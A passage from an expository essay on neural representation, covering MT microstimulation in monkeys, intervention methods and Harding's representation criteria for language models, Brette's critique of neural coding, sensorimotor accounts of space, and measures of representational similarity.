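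Pressure on the eyeball makes people see light, so the rest of the brain uses the retina's activity as a sign of light, whatever caused it. Someone who considers only present use can therefore conclude, without appealing to evolutionary history, that the activity represents light.

Another of their examples counters this reply. They imagine a sea creature whose receptors respond to both light and touch, and which swims towards whichever receptors are active. It behaves the same way in both cases, so its present use of the receptors does not show which feature they represent. If biologists found that its ancestors' food lay in well-lit water, and found no comparable benefit from swimming towards a touch, they could call the receptors light receptors and the response to touch a side effect. They would be relying on evidence about ecology and evolution, because recordings and behaviour could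 not settle the question. Such evidence is often thin, however, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein warn against inventing evolutionary stories when it is missing.

### Changing a monkey's report of motion

Neuroscientists usually set purpose aside and test for present use. Pohl and colleagues call this *functionality*: a neural response is functional if later processes that need information about a feature get it from that response. Correlations can't establish it. Suppose the response to an apple's ripeness spills over into a neighbouring area that has no part in the decision to eat. Activity in that area will correlate with both the ripeness and the decision, because all of them are linked to the original response. (Information that a decoder can recover does sometimes prove to have no effect on behaviour.)

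Holding the stimulus fixed gives limited evidence that the brain uses a signal. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment by Bradley and colleagues with a picture of a rotating transparent cylinder, which can seem to turn either way. Activity in the motion area MT predicted which way the viewer would report, although the picture had not changed. But some unrecorded area could still have driven both MT and the report. An experimenter has to change MT activity directly to rule that out.

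Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, did this in MT. More than 90% of neurons there respond selectively to the direction of motion, and neighbouring neurons prefer the same direction. A monkey looked at a fixed point while dots flickered in a window elsewhere on a screen. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest appeared at random positions. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and got a drink if it was right.

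The experimenters placed the window over the part of the visual field that a cluster of neurons covered, and chose the direction that the cluster responded to most strongly as one of the two directions. On a random half of the trials, they passed 10-microampere pulses through the electrode, 200 per second, for as long as the dots were on. Based on earlier work, they expected this to directly excite neurons within about 85 micrometres of the tip.

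To measure the effect, one can fit a curve of the form

P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b₀ + b₁c + b₂m)])

Here P(preferred) is the probability that the monkey reports the preferred direction, c is the percentage of dots moving together (negative when they move opposite to the preferred direction), and m is 1 on trials with current and 0 on the others. The ratio b₂/b₁ expresses the current's effect as an equivalent percentage of dots. The current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction at one site, and another 20.1% at a second site.

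The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys. At 29 of those 30, it biased the monkeys' reports towards the neurons' preferred direction. If the bias had been equally likely to go either way at each site, a result this lopsided would occur about three times in 100 million.

Three findings suggest that the current affected the monkeys' perception and did not merely move their eyes. The positions of the two lights varied from site to site, with no fixed relation to the neurons' preferred direction. In one electrode penetration, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. Stimulation also had little or no effect when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the neurons covered.

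Newsome and colleagues also destroyed small parts of MT chemically. On the affected side of the visual field, the monkeys then needed a percentage of coherent dots three to eight times higher, but they could still see faint stationary stripes as well as before. They recovered from small lesions within a week, so other pathways can take over some of MT's function. After a complete lesion on one side, some of the impairment was permanent.

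This is about as strong as evidence of use gets in a brain, because the effect was specific to the proposed content. A general disturbance would only have made the monkeys worse at the task. When the dots moved one way and the current made the monkey report the other, the neurons also produced an error, having the effect appropriate to a motion that wasn't there. Baker and colleagues suggest identifying misrepresentations by this kind of "as if" effect. The result covers only part of motion perception, though, because Newsome and colleagues chose a display that suited MT and gave other mechanisms little information to use.

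Even when a signal affects behaviour, the experimenter may be wrong about which feature it represents. Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, imagines people who judge the masses of objects from pictures. They might do well by noticing that some objects look like rock and others like paper. A decoder could then recover mass from the activity that encodes texture, and that activity would guide the judgements, even if the visual system doesn't represent mass.

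Brooke-Wilson also thinks that tests of behaviour miss some representations. For example, the visual system may compute an object's apparent size before correcting for its distance, without making the uncorrected value available to decisions. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem because they count effects on later stages of the brain as use. To address his first complaint, Brooke-Wilson recommends looking for related representations and the predictions they produce together. If a brain represents mass, researchers should also find activity that predicts how deeply a falling object will dent a pillow.

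### Intervening on artificial networks

Experimenters can control an artificial network much better than a monkey's brain, because they can set any number in an activation while keeping the input fixed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues list patching, steering and ablation among the usual ways to infer what an internal component does. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) is an early paper that combines a probe with a direct change to a language model's internal state.

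*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another input. A researcher might save an activation while a language model processes a sentence with a plural subject, then insert it while the model processes one with a singular subject. If the predicted verb changes from "is" to "are", later layers respond to some difference between the two activations. Replacing the whole activation also changes any other information in it that differs between the sentences, so researchers often replace only its component along one direction.

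*Steering* adds a direction v to an activation h with some strength α:

h′ = h + αv

A common choice for v is the average activation for plural sentences minus the average for singular ones. *Ablation* in its simplest form deletes a direction. If v has length 1, this gives

h′ = h − (h·v)v

where h·v is the weighted sum of h with v as its weights. Suppose h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Adding 3v gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the weighted sum to 5, and deleting v gives (0.8, −0.6), which lowers it to 0. A linear probe that reads only this direction will then give the same answer for every input.

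Researchers can also compare two networks by *stitching* them together. They feed the activations from an early layer of one network into the later layers of another, usually through a simple fitted map. If the combined network performs nearly as well as the original, the second network's later layers can use the first network's activations. Stitching therefore compares networks by use, whereas a table of distances compares only how their activations are arranged. The map must be simple, because a powerful one could perform the computation that the experimenter credits to the first network.

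All these methods can put a network into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this happens often, across many kinds of intervention, and mentions experiments that multiplied activity by up to 15. The divergence can be harmless if the directions in which the state is unusual have no effect on later layers. In cases the paper calls "pernicious", it makes the experiment succeed through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

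Patching can make a network seem to use a signal that has no effect on its output for real sentences. For example, a network might have two internal numbers that are (0, 0) for every singular sentence and (1, 1) for every plural one. Its later layers choose a plural verb if the second number is 1, and they never read the first number by itself. They also contain a leftover unit that pushes towards a plural verb when the first number exceeds the second, which never happens on real sentences. If a researcher patches the first number to 1 on a singular sentence, the numbers become (1, 0), the leftover unit fires, and the verb becomes plural. The researcher then concludes that the network uses the first number.

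Setting the first number to 0 in a plural sentence would expose the mistake, because the state becomes (0, 1) and the verb stays plural. Adding and removing a signal are therefore separate tests, and a claim about use should pass both. Passing both tests won't rule out every false route in a large network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) observes that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known cases to check a detection method against.

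Electrical stimulation has a similar weakness, because neurons don't normally fire in step with a 200 Hz pulse. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, explains that combining the current with a visual stimulus, as in the work on MT, should produce a more natural pattern of activity than current alone.

### Harding's criteria for language models

Harding turned the philosophers' requirements into tests for language models. She considers a model that performs a task, the activations that one layer produces over the inputs to the task, and a property such as whether a sentence's subject is singular. The activations represent the property if they meet three criteria:

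1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A probe tests the first criterion. If Z is the property, h the activation and L the probe's average error on new inputs, measured as cross-entropy, then

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L

so a probe with a small enough error guarantees some information.

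Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the later layers extract the property from the activation. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. She considers every successful probe that the later layers might plausibly resemble, which for now means linear probes no larger than they need to be. She calls an intervention an *ablation* if it raises the entropy of all these probes' predictions about the property while barely changing what other probes predict about other properties. For instance, if the probability a probe gives to "singular" falls from 99% to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. The model uses the information if the ablation makes its output worse in the expected way.

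Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If ablating grammatical number makes it choose each verb half the time, the model was using number. If it instead chooses "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the ablation must have damaged something else.

For misrepresentation, Harding reverses the procedure. She imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to the model treating "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activation so that the probes assign "noun" a higher probability, again keeping other properties the same. If a probe's probability for "noun" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, its distance from the truth (the Kullback–Leibler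 divergence) falls from log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits to log₂(1/0.8) = 0.3 bits. The explanation holds if BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

No experiment can check every possible probe or every other property. Harding therefore treats her tests as ideals that real experiments can approach by training several probes, controlling for many properties and comparing each intervention with random changes of the same size. The tests can still reveal flaws in existing methods. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding argues that *iterative null space projection*, which deletes directions that linear probes use, can't distinguish the proposed property from others that might explain the result.

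*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that her criteria tie representation to a single task. If the same activations represent number in one task but not in another, it becomes harder to use a representation to explain what a model does in general. The paper also considers the misrepresentation criterion unnecessary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when a model's internal state resembles a belief, finds the criterion redundant for that purpose.

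The objection about tasks has some force, since people hope to find representations that a model reuses. Testing the same activations on several tasks can partly answer it. As for misrepresentation, the corrective test is valuable evidence even if it isn't part of the definition, because almost any damage to a network makes its output worse, but few changes repair a particular mistake without affecting anything else.

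### Swampman and trained networks

If functions come from history, a system without a history has no functions. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a man. Swampman walks, talks and recognises dogs as the original does. But evolution never selected the brain state he enters when he sees a dog, and he has never learned anything, so on the classical versions of teleosemantics that state represents nothing. Many people find this hard to accept, because every recording and intervention would give the same result in both men.

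In Landau and Keren's account, Shea replies by accepting that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. They start to acquire functions once Swampman acts, gets feedback and keeps the behaviour that works, because learning can supply functions as well as evolution can. This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but for a short time two men with identical brains still differ in what their brains represent. To avoid even that difference, one can define function by what a state now contributes to the system's goals, but one must then explain what determines those goals.

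Shea's reply matters more for artificial networks than for thought experiments about imaginary men. Networks did not evolve as animals did, but training keeps parameter changes that improve performance, which gives networks the kind of history Shea requires. His account also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones, which the information view could not do. On Shea's account, the activations of a language model with random parameters represent nothing, because nothing has stabilised any use of them.

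A task function is in one way easier to identify in a trained network than in an animal, because engineers write down the training objective. But Harding points out that language models usually go through several stages of training with different objectives, and people then use them for tasks that no stage optimised them for. She thinks it is unclear whether picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with the parameters fixed, counts as the kind of learning that gives a state a function. The choice of objective also affects whether a model's states concern text or the world the text describes.

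She avoids the issue in her own tests by stipulating the task and requiring no history. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the parameters of a trained model, the copy would pass every test the original passed.

### What use leaves undecided

A signal's present use and its history can both fail to settle what it represents. In the motion experiment, the monkeys kept their gaze fixed, so leftward motion on the screen always produced the same motion across the retina. The current shifted reports of both equally, which shows that the neurons affect judgements of motion, but not which of the two motions they represent. Harding accepts a similar limit for language models. If two properties always occur together in the training data, and no intervention can change the information about one without changing the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations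 represent.

Experimenters can often test cases in which the candidates differ. When a monkey's eyes follow a moving target, for example, the target moves on the screen but its image barely moves across the retina. Similarly, a researcher can write sentences that have one of two linguistic properties that usually occur together, but not the other. Such experiments rule out many descriptions that the original data allowed, but they show only what a system responds to. The frog is already known to strike at cardboard, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is making a mistake.

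The answer makes no difference to predicting or changing what the frog does. It matters when someone says that a state is wrong, because that claim assumes the state has a function. A researcher who says this about a frog, a patient or a language model should specify the function and give evidence for it.

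## The view that neural codes exist only for the observer

Researchers describe a neural signal from outside when they state its function, decode a tone from a recording, or compare distances between responses with distances between stimuli. They know both the stimulus and the spikes, whereas the brain has only the spikes. Romain Brette, a neuroscientist at the Vision Institute in Paris, bases a general objection to the coding metaphor on this difference in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018). He thinks that the experimenter can learn about the stimulus from a neural code, but the animal can learn very little from it. He argues that a tuning curve holds only under the conditions of the experiment, that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its symbols stand for, and that spikes are actions in a loop between brain and world. More than two dozen commentaries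 accompanied his article.

### What a tuning curve leaves out

Neuroscientists say that a neuron in the primary visual cortex "codes for orientation" when its firing rate varies with the tilt of a bar. The graph of rate against tilt is the neuron's tuning curve. In the blog post *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*, Brette objects that "codes" means no more than "varies" unless someone can work back from the rate to the tilt. Doing so requires the tuning curve, which the experimenter measured by showing bars of known tilt at a known contrast.

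Suppose a unit's firing rate depends on both the tilt θ away from upright and the contrast c, which runs from 0 to 1:

r = 40c cos²θ

| Tilt | Rate at full contrast | Rate at half contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 40 | 20 |
| 45° | 20 | 10 |
| 60° | 10 | 5 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter who shows every bar at full contrast and records 20 spikes per second from this unit can infer that the bar was tilted by 45° in one direction or the other. The rest of the brain lacks this information about contrast, so the unit's firing rate alone cannot rule out an upright bar at half contrast, a bar tilted by 30° at two-thirds contrast, or no bar at all.

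A second unit with the rate 40c sin²θ would help, because the two rates add up to 40c and the first unit's share of the total is therefore cos²θ at any contrast. An upright bar at half contrast now gives (20, 0), and a bar tilted by 45° at full contrast gives (20, 20). Brette agrees that a code for orientation shouldn't depend on contrast, as the invariance view requires, and that several neurons may do better than one. But someone given these pairs of numbers without explanation could calculate the share and still not know that it had anything to do with tilt.

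Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, a reply to his commentators, argues that a long list of numbers, like a single number, is a code only for an observer. He says the same about relations between responses. Two responses may be closer to each other than to a third, but only the observer notices this, so on his view the responses have the relation without representing it. This argument is not enough to refute the structural view, because some relations between cells, such as those between neighbouring place cells, affect later brain activity whether or not anyone notices them.

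His point about adaptation is harder to answer. Many sensory neurons fire less and less while a stimulus stays the same, and neuroscientists often explain this as a way of transmitting more information. The extra information is available only to a reader who knows how the code has changed. An experimenter can work that out from the stimulus, but the brain would have to compensate for it without separate access to the stimulus.

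Adding a downstream decoder doesn't explain what neural firing stands for. Brette uses the direction of a sound as his example in *Why does a constant stimulus feel constant?* and neighbouring posts. A neural decoder outputs more firing, not a direction, and someone still has to say what that firing stands for. Correlation with a stimulus isn't enough either. Blood flow in the visual cortex varies with the orientation of what an animal sees, but presumably no part of the brain reads orientation from it.

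### Spikes as actions

Brette prefers to say that neurons act on one another, because a spike is brief and changes the cells it reaches, unlike a painting, which stays on the wall for people to look at. In the stretch reflex, for example, a sensory neuron fires when a muscle lengthens and excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. Brette thinks one can explain the reflex by showing that the circuit and the muscle together settle at a stable length, without looking for a code for stretch or a subtraction that the motor neuron performs.

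He calls the usual picture the "bureaucratic model of the brain". In it, neurons are like officials who each fill in a form, such as "orientation", and pass it to the next official, who reads it at no particular time and without affecting it. But real neurons influence each other continuously, and the animal's movements change what its senses pick up.

The stretch reflex is weaker evidence against neural codes than Brette suggests. The reflex is stable only because the sensory neuron's firing varies with stretch. If the firing varied with temperature instead, the muscle would contract at the wrong times. An explanation of the reflex therefore has to include the correlation between firing and stretch that a coding theorist would measure, even if it never uses the word "code".

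Brette also describes a case where he thinks the metaphor misled researchers. For decades, physiologists believed that cells in the lateral superior olive, part of the brainstem, encoded the difference in loudness between the ears. In 2018 Franken, Joris and Smith found that earlier experimenters had mistakenly recorded from local interneurons. They had missed the cells that send signals to other areas because those cells fire only briefly in response to sounds from the side. A believer in codes could reasonably reply that the mistake was to record from the wrong cells.

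Brette accepts representation in some senses. A cat can hear a click lasting 100 microseconds and turn its eyes towards the source after the sound has stopped. A simple feedback rule, such as turning the head until both ears hear the sound equally loudly, can't explain this. Brette accepts that the cat's behaviour depends on an abstract property, the location of the source, but he argues that it doesn't follow that some neurons encode this location for others to read. He also allows that talk of communication suits the conversion of light into electrical signals, and perhaps the optic nerve, where a lot of activity has to pass through a narrow channel.

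### Meaning from movement

If the brain has no dictionary for its signals, their meaning must come from somewhere else. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, propose that it comes from how the signals change when the organism moves. For example, turning the eyes shifts the whole image on the retina but does not change the sound at the ears. On their account, seeing consists in mastering these regularities, and the outside world serves as its own representation, which the organism can consult by looking again.

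Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, showed that an organism can use such regularities to learn a fact about the world without knowing what any of its signals stand for. Their procedure finds the number of dimensions of physical space, although the organism starts without knowing which inputs come from an eye or which outputs move a neck. The brain can only issue motor commands and observe the changes that result, according to *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, the Neurorobotics Project's documentation for a reimplementation.

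Write the sensory input as S = φ(M, E), where M is the motor command and E is the state of the environment. Different sensors would give different values of S, but as long as they provide the same information, they agree about which situations produce equal inputs. If the organism and everything around it shift one metre to the left, for example, no input changes. A shift of the environment alone must therefore have the same effect on the senses as the opposite shift of the organism. The procedure looks for changes that either one can produce:

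1. Keep the environment still, make many small movements around one posture, and record how the inputs change. Count the independent directions of change, b.
2. Keep the motor command fixed, let the environment change, and count the independent directions again, e.
3. Pool the two sets of changes and count the independent directions in the pool, n.
4. Calculate b + e − n, the number of independent directions that the two sets share.

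The shared directions correspond to rigid movements (shifts and rotations). A space of d dimensions has d independent shifts and d(d − 1)/2 independent rotations. The total is d(d + 1)/2, which is 1 for a line, 3 for a plane and 6 for three-dimensional space.

Suppose a creature at position x on a straight track has a pupil of width a. Two lamps on the track, at y₁ and y₂, move independently, and the creature's three inputs are (y₁ − x, y₂ − x, a). Moving along the track changes the inputs in the direction (−1, −1, 0), and opening the pupil changes them in the direction (0, 0, 1), so the creature's own actions span b = 2 dimensions. The lamps change the inputs in the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so they span e = 2. Together these directions span all three inputs, so n = 3. The creature and the lamps therefore share b + e − n = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 dimension, which matches the one-dimensional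 track. The shared direction is (1, 1, 0), which the creature produces by backing away and the lamps produce by moving forward together. Any smooth, reversible scrambling of the inputs leaves all these counts the same.

Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, applied a more robust version of the algorithm to a simulated rat's head. The head had 80 light-sensitive cells, two ears and eight whiskers, and a random matrix mixed these 90 signals into 300 inputs. A second random matrix turned 300 motor outputs into 16 settings for the position of the head, the direction of the eyes, and the opening of the pupils and eyelids. The algorithm found 14 directions of change due to the body, rather than 16, because a pupil and its eyelids both only alter how much light enters the eye. It found 27 due to the environment,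 which had nine sources that could each move in three dimensions. The two sets combined had 35 independent directions, so 14 + 27 − 35 = 6 were common to both.

The algorithm also identified the motor commands for the six shared directions. These commands moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands moved the head, eyes and eyelids without coordination. The simulated rat, and not just its designers, could therefore use this structure. Recovering an arena's shape from co-firing cells also required no labelled stimuli, but it did not give the animal this control over its own signals.

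The simulation simplified the problem in several ways. The sensors responded without delay and registered every change in the environment, and Philipona and colleagues kept the environment still for the first step. An organism could check whether its environment is still by returning to an earlier posture and seeing whether the earlier inputs came back, but a real environment may not stay still long enough. The algorithm also didn't separate shifts from rotations, and finding objects was still a distant goal. The simulation shows that an organism could discover the dimension of space without a code book, but not whether any brain does so.

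### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

If the location of a response in the brain determined its meaning, an animal should treat activity in its auditory cortex as sound even when light caused it. *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) describes surgery on newborn ferrets that makes some retinal cells grow connections to the auditory thalamus, from which visual signals reach the auditory cortex.

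In 2000 von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested how such ferrets behave. They rewired only one half of the brain, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains. They taught the ferrets to go to one side when the normal half received a light and to the other side when they heard a sound. When the rewired half then received a light, the ferrets went to the side for lights. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell coarse stripes from finer ones, though with lower acuity than normal vision.

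The location of a response in the cortex therefore isn't enough to tell whether the animal treats it as light or sound. This fits the sensorimotor account, since the rewired signals presumably change with eye and head movements as visual signals do. But the surgery changed both the cortex's input and how that input depends on movement, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

A defender of codes can also explain the ferrets' behavior. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that the rewired cortex develops groups of cells with the same preferred orientation, a hallmark of the visual cortex. Perhaps the auditory cortex acquired a visual code, and the areas that receive its output learned to use it as the animal grew up. Separating the two explanations would require ferrets whose rewired signals have the statistics of natural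 images but don't change when the animal moves. The ferrets' choice of side in the original experiment shows only that they treated the stimulus more like a light than like a sound, which isn't enough to support Mind Hacks' conclusion that they experience it as visual.

### Parts, loops and borrowed structure

Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, respond to Brette's claims about causes but not to those about representation. Brette claimed that only the whole organism has functions, and that the parts of a brain hold one another in place like the parts of a tent. Barack and Jaegle point out that biologists routinely assign functions to parts. The heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it, even if these functions serve the animal's goals.

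They also think that dividing a task into smaller ones avoids the need for a reader inside the head. A psychological ability can be divided into simpler, less psychological operations, until the simplest involve no psychology and can be described as ordinary physiology. A chain of steps that a machine repeats many times can closely approximate a system with loops, in which all the parts influence one another. Researchers have used networks that work in discrete steps to model handwriting, speech and the control of robots.

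Brette answers with the example of a car park that has ten spaces for twelve employees. People who arrive early find a space, and anyone who decides to come earlier will find one too, so observing and intervening both suggest that arrival time causes success. But if the boss tells everybody to come earlier, two people will still have nowhere to park. The example is a fair warning about experiments like the stimulation of MT, because changing one part while everything else stays fixed can mislead us about how the whole system works.

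Yet the explanation of the boss's mistake refers to parts, namely spaces, cars and the rule that each car fills one space. The same is true of Brette's other example, three gears that all touch one another. Any two could turn on their own, but the three together are stuck, because touching gears must turn in opposite directions and three gears can't all turn opposite to each other. Both examples count against studying neurons in isolation, but not against explaining a system by its parts and their arrangement, which is what Barack and Jaegle defend.

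Function-based theories of content explain a signal's meaning by what the signal does for the animal, so no reader has to interpret it. Richmond, in *What is a theory of neural representation for?*, instead asks what scientists gain by talking of representation, and doesn't look for a special property that the word picks out. In his view, the word lets them project the structure of a familiar domain onto an unfamiliar mechanism. Someone who found a computer on a beach might call its electrical pulses 1s and 0s and describe its circuits as adding numbers, which would suggest testable ideas about which parts affect which. Historians do much the same when they say that a pin and slot in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, represent an irregularity in the moon's motion.

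Richmond calls this a realist account. The observer supplies the astronomy, but whether the gears are arranged as the astronomical model implies doesn't depend on the observer. The observer has more freedom in choosing the interpretation. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. The circuit computes "and" if high stands for 1, and "or" if high stands for 0. Both descriptions predict the same voltages, so an engineer can use either, and the circuit doesn't determine which is correct. Richmond's account explains how coding talk can be useful even if Brette is right that the code belongs to the observer. It doesn't explain what a response means to the animal, which O'Regan and Noë, at least, try to do.

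### Labelling an activation

Researchers often label a unit or a direction in a language model by collecting the texts that activate it most. If the top twenty texts all mention harbours, they say it represents harbours. They are in the position of Brette's experimenter, because they see both the text and the activation, while the later layers receive the activation without the label.

His warning about tuning curves applies here too. The label holds for the texts the researcher sampled, and looking only at the strongest responses can make a unit seem less ambiguous than it is. The unit that responded to tilt and contrast reaches its maximum rate of 40 only for an upright bar at full contrast, but many different bars produce a rate of 20. Similarly, a moderate activation might come from a passing mention of a harbour or from a long passage about tides.

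Brette's objection about bureaucracy applies much less to a transformer. Its layers run in a fixed order, and later layers read an earlier activation without altering it, so the model does pass information from one stage to the next. Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) argue in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* that coding is an insufficient guide for building systems that learn to pursue goals in a changing environment. The sensorimotor account raises a related doubt about models trained only to predict stored text, since their outputs during that training don't affect their later inputs. A model that acts and then learns from the results has more of what O'Regan and Noë think gives signals their significance.

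After looking only at texts that excite a unit, a researcher can say that its activation varies with mentions of harbours in that sample. The activation's role in the model may need a different description. Later layers might use it to make "ship" a more likely next word or to make the output more formal, or they might not use it.

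## Which recodings leave a representation the same

A researcher can choose the numbers that describe a layer as well as the label for a unit. Rotating the layer's coordinates, stretching some of them or scrambling every pattern leaves the network's behaviour unchanged if the next layer undoes the change. The views first differ on whether the recoded layer still has the same representation.

On the information view, any one-to-one recoding leaves a representation the same. The invariance view, if it requires a linear reader, can allow rotations and stretches but not scrambling. On the structural view, a recoding must preserve the relations that matter. If those relations are distances, a rotation preserves them but a stretch may not. If representation requires use, whether a recoding leaves it the same depends on what later stages can still do with the recoded activity. Any claim that two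 systems share a structure therefore assumes a set of permitted recodings, stated or not.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know the structure of the external world but not its intrinsic qualities. The mathematician Max Newman thought that this left us knowing almost nothing. His paper *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) defines two sets as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of the first set stand in a relation R exactly when their partners in the second stand in a relation S. For example, a group of people, some of whom know each other, has the same structure as a set of dots, one for each person, with lines joining the dots of people who know each other.

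If we know only that some relation S on the response patterns matches a relation R on the stimuli, we learn nothing about the patterns except how many there are. For example, tones at 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 Hz can be paired in order with four arbitrary response patterns, such as (3, 1), (0, 7), (5, 5) and (2, 0). Let R hold between tones an octave apart, and let S hold between the first and second patterns, the second and third, the third and fourth, and no others. The two sets then have the same structure. A suitable S exists for each of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the patterns with the tones.

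Fixing S in advance changes this. Suppose straight-line distances between patterns must be proportional to distances in octaves. Then none of the 24 pairings works for the patterns above. For (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), only the correct order and its reverse work. That is a real finding about the patterns, but a weak one, since random labels would produce it one time in twelve. The 15 states that Shepard and Chipman used allow about 1.3 trillion pairings, so a close match is much harder to get by chance.

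Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, argues that "same structure" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which relations must be preserved. For example, the whole numbers and the fractions can be paired off one to one, so they have the same structure as bare sets, but no pairing preserves their order, because there is always another fraction between two fractions and no whole number between 2 and 3. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* makes the related point that Russell can be read as claiming that we know how particular relations are structured, which is far from trivial even if we can't identify the objects. Both replies remove the logical difficulty but leave open which relations to choose.

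One answer is to count only physically real relations, which would exclude an S that exists only as a list of pairs. In a passage quoted in *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, Newman says that this defence ends up relying on a "much less tenable" distinction between trivial and important relations. Neuroscience supports his objection, because the distance between two firing patterns, the distance between two cells in the tissue and the strength of the cells' connection are all physically real, yet they can give three different structures.

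A better answer counts only relations that the system exploits, as Gładziejewski's second condition requires. A bare list of pairs has no effect on any animal, unlike the connections between place cells. But a recording alone rarely shows which relations a system exploits, so claims about structure would then depend partly on evidence about use.

### What similarity measures ignore

Researchers usually compare two systems using a standard measure, and the choice of measure determines which recodings leave a representation the same. All the measures below are computed from both systems' responses to the same stimuli.

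Canonical correlation finds the weighted sums of activity in one system that correlate best with weighted sums in the other. Procrustes distance rescales both sets of responses to the same overall size, rotates or reflects one to fit the other, and measures the remaining mismatch. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes the two systems' stimulus-by-neuron grids, X and Y, and subtracts each column's average. It then calculates

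CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Distance-table correlation is the comparison used in representational similarity analysis. Neighbour overlap asks what share of each stimulus's nearest neighbours are the same in both systems, and topological measures count features such as loops and cavities.

Suppose two neurons respond to four stimuli with (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), relative to their average rates. These points form a square. A second system is identical except that its first neuron responds three times as strongly, which turns the square into a rectangle. The last column of the table compares the two systems.

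| Measure | Ignores | Detects | Square against rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | Any invertible linear recoding, including unequal stretching | Loss of a linearly decodable direction; most nonlinear scrambling | 1 (perfect match) |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection, shifts, overall size | Unequal stretching, bending | 0.46 (0 is a perfect match) |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, shifts, overall size | Unequal stretching, especially along directions with the most variation | 0.78 |
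| Distance-table correlation | Rotation, reflection, shifts, overall size; with rank correlation, any change that keeps the distances in order | Changes in relative distance | 0.56 |
| Neighbour overlap | Changes that leave the nearest neighbours the same | Changes in which stimuli are nearest | 1, using the two nearest |
| Counts of loops and cavities | Bending and moderate stretching | Tearing the shape or joining parts of it | One loop in each |

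These scores are all valid. If the noise stays the same size, tripling one neuron's response makes some stimuli easier to tell apart, so a measure that registers the change detects a real difference. But if the next stage gives that neuron a third of its former weight, the average input to that stage stays the same.

Canonical correlation can greatly overstate how similar two systems are. With four stimuli and three neurons in each system, it almost always gives a perfect score, whatever the responses are and whichever of the 24 pairings the researcher uses, because the weighted sums can fit any four points. Newman's objection therefore applies again when there is too little data.

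The choice of distance within representational similarity analysis is also unsettled. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić argues that straight-line distance and correlation-based distance pick out different mechanisms in the brain and the network, and that nothing currently shows which is relevant to recognising objects.

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, propose discarding some of the distances on purpose. Noise makes very small distances unreliable. Very large ones may matter little, because moving two stimuli further apart doesn't help once a reader can tell them apart perfectly. They choose a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and replace each distance d with

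- 0 if d ≤ l
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d lies between l and u
- 1 if d ≥ u

If the responses to three tones lie 1, 2 and 3 units apart, setting l = 1 and u = 2 changes those distances to 0, 1 and 1. The two closest tones now count as in the same place, and the third is equally far from both. Moving l and u closer together leaves little more than a list of which stimuli are neighbours.

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested whether such tables could match a brain area to the same area in other people, and a network layer to the same layer in networks trained from different random starting points. The tables did this about as well as the full distances. Much of the exact geometry is therefore unnecessary for identifying an area or a layer, though it could still matter to whatever reads the activity.

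### Matching tables from different features

Two systems that respond to different features can also have matching distance tables if those features happen to vary together. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) deliberately built such cases in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

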